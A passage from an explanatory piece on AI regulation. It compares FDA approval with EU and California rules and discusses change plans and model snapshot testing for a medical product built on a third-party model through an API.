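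There is also no equivalent of the FDA's approval. The AI Office receives Model Reports and can intervene, but companies do not need its permission to release each model, and California's law requires disclosure but not approval. A developer could still ask an outside evaluator to review its plan in advance. For a general-purpose model, the plan would have to cover only particular kinds of update and particular claims, and every new version would still need some open-ended testing for changes the plan did not list.

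A medical product built on a general-purpose model may need both approaches. Suppose the hospital buys diagnostic software that runs on the chatbot company's model through an API. The software's manufacturer can plan its own changes, but it does not control how the underlying model is trained. It would have to either use a fixed snapshot or include snapshot changes in its plan and run the agreed tests before each one. If it used an alias, the medical product could change before the manufacturer had tested it.
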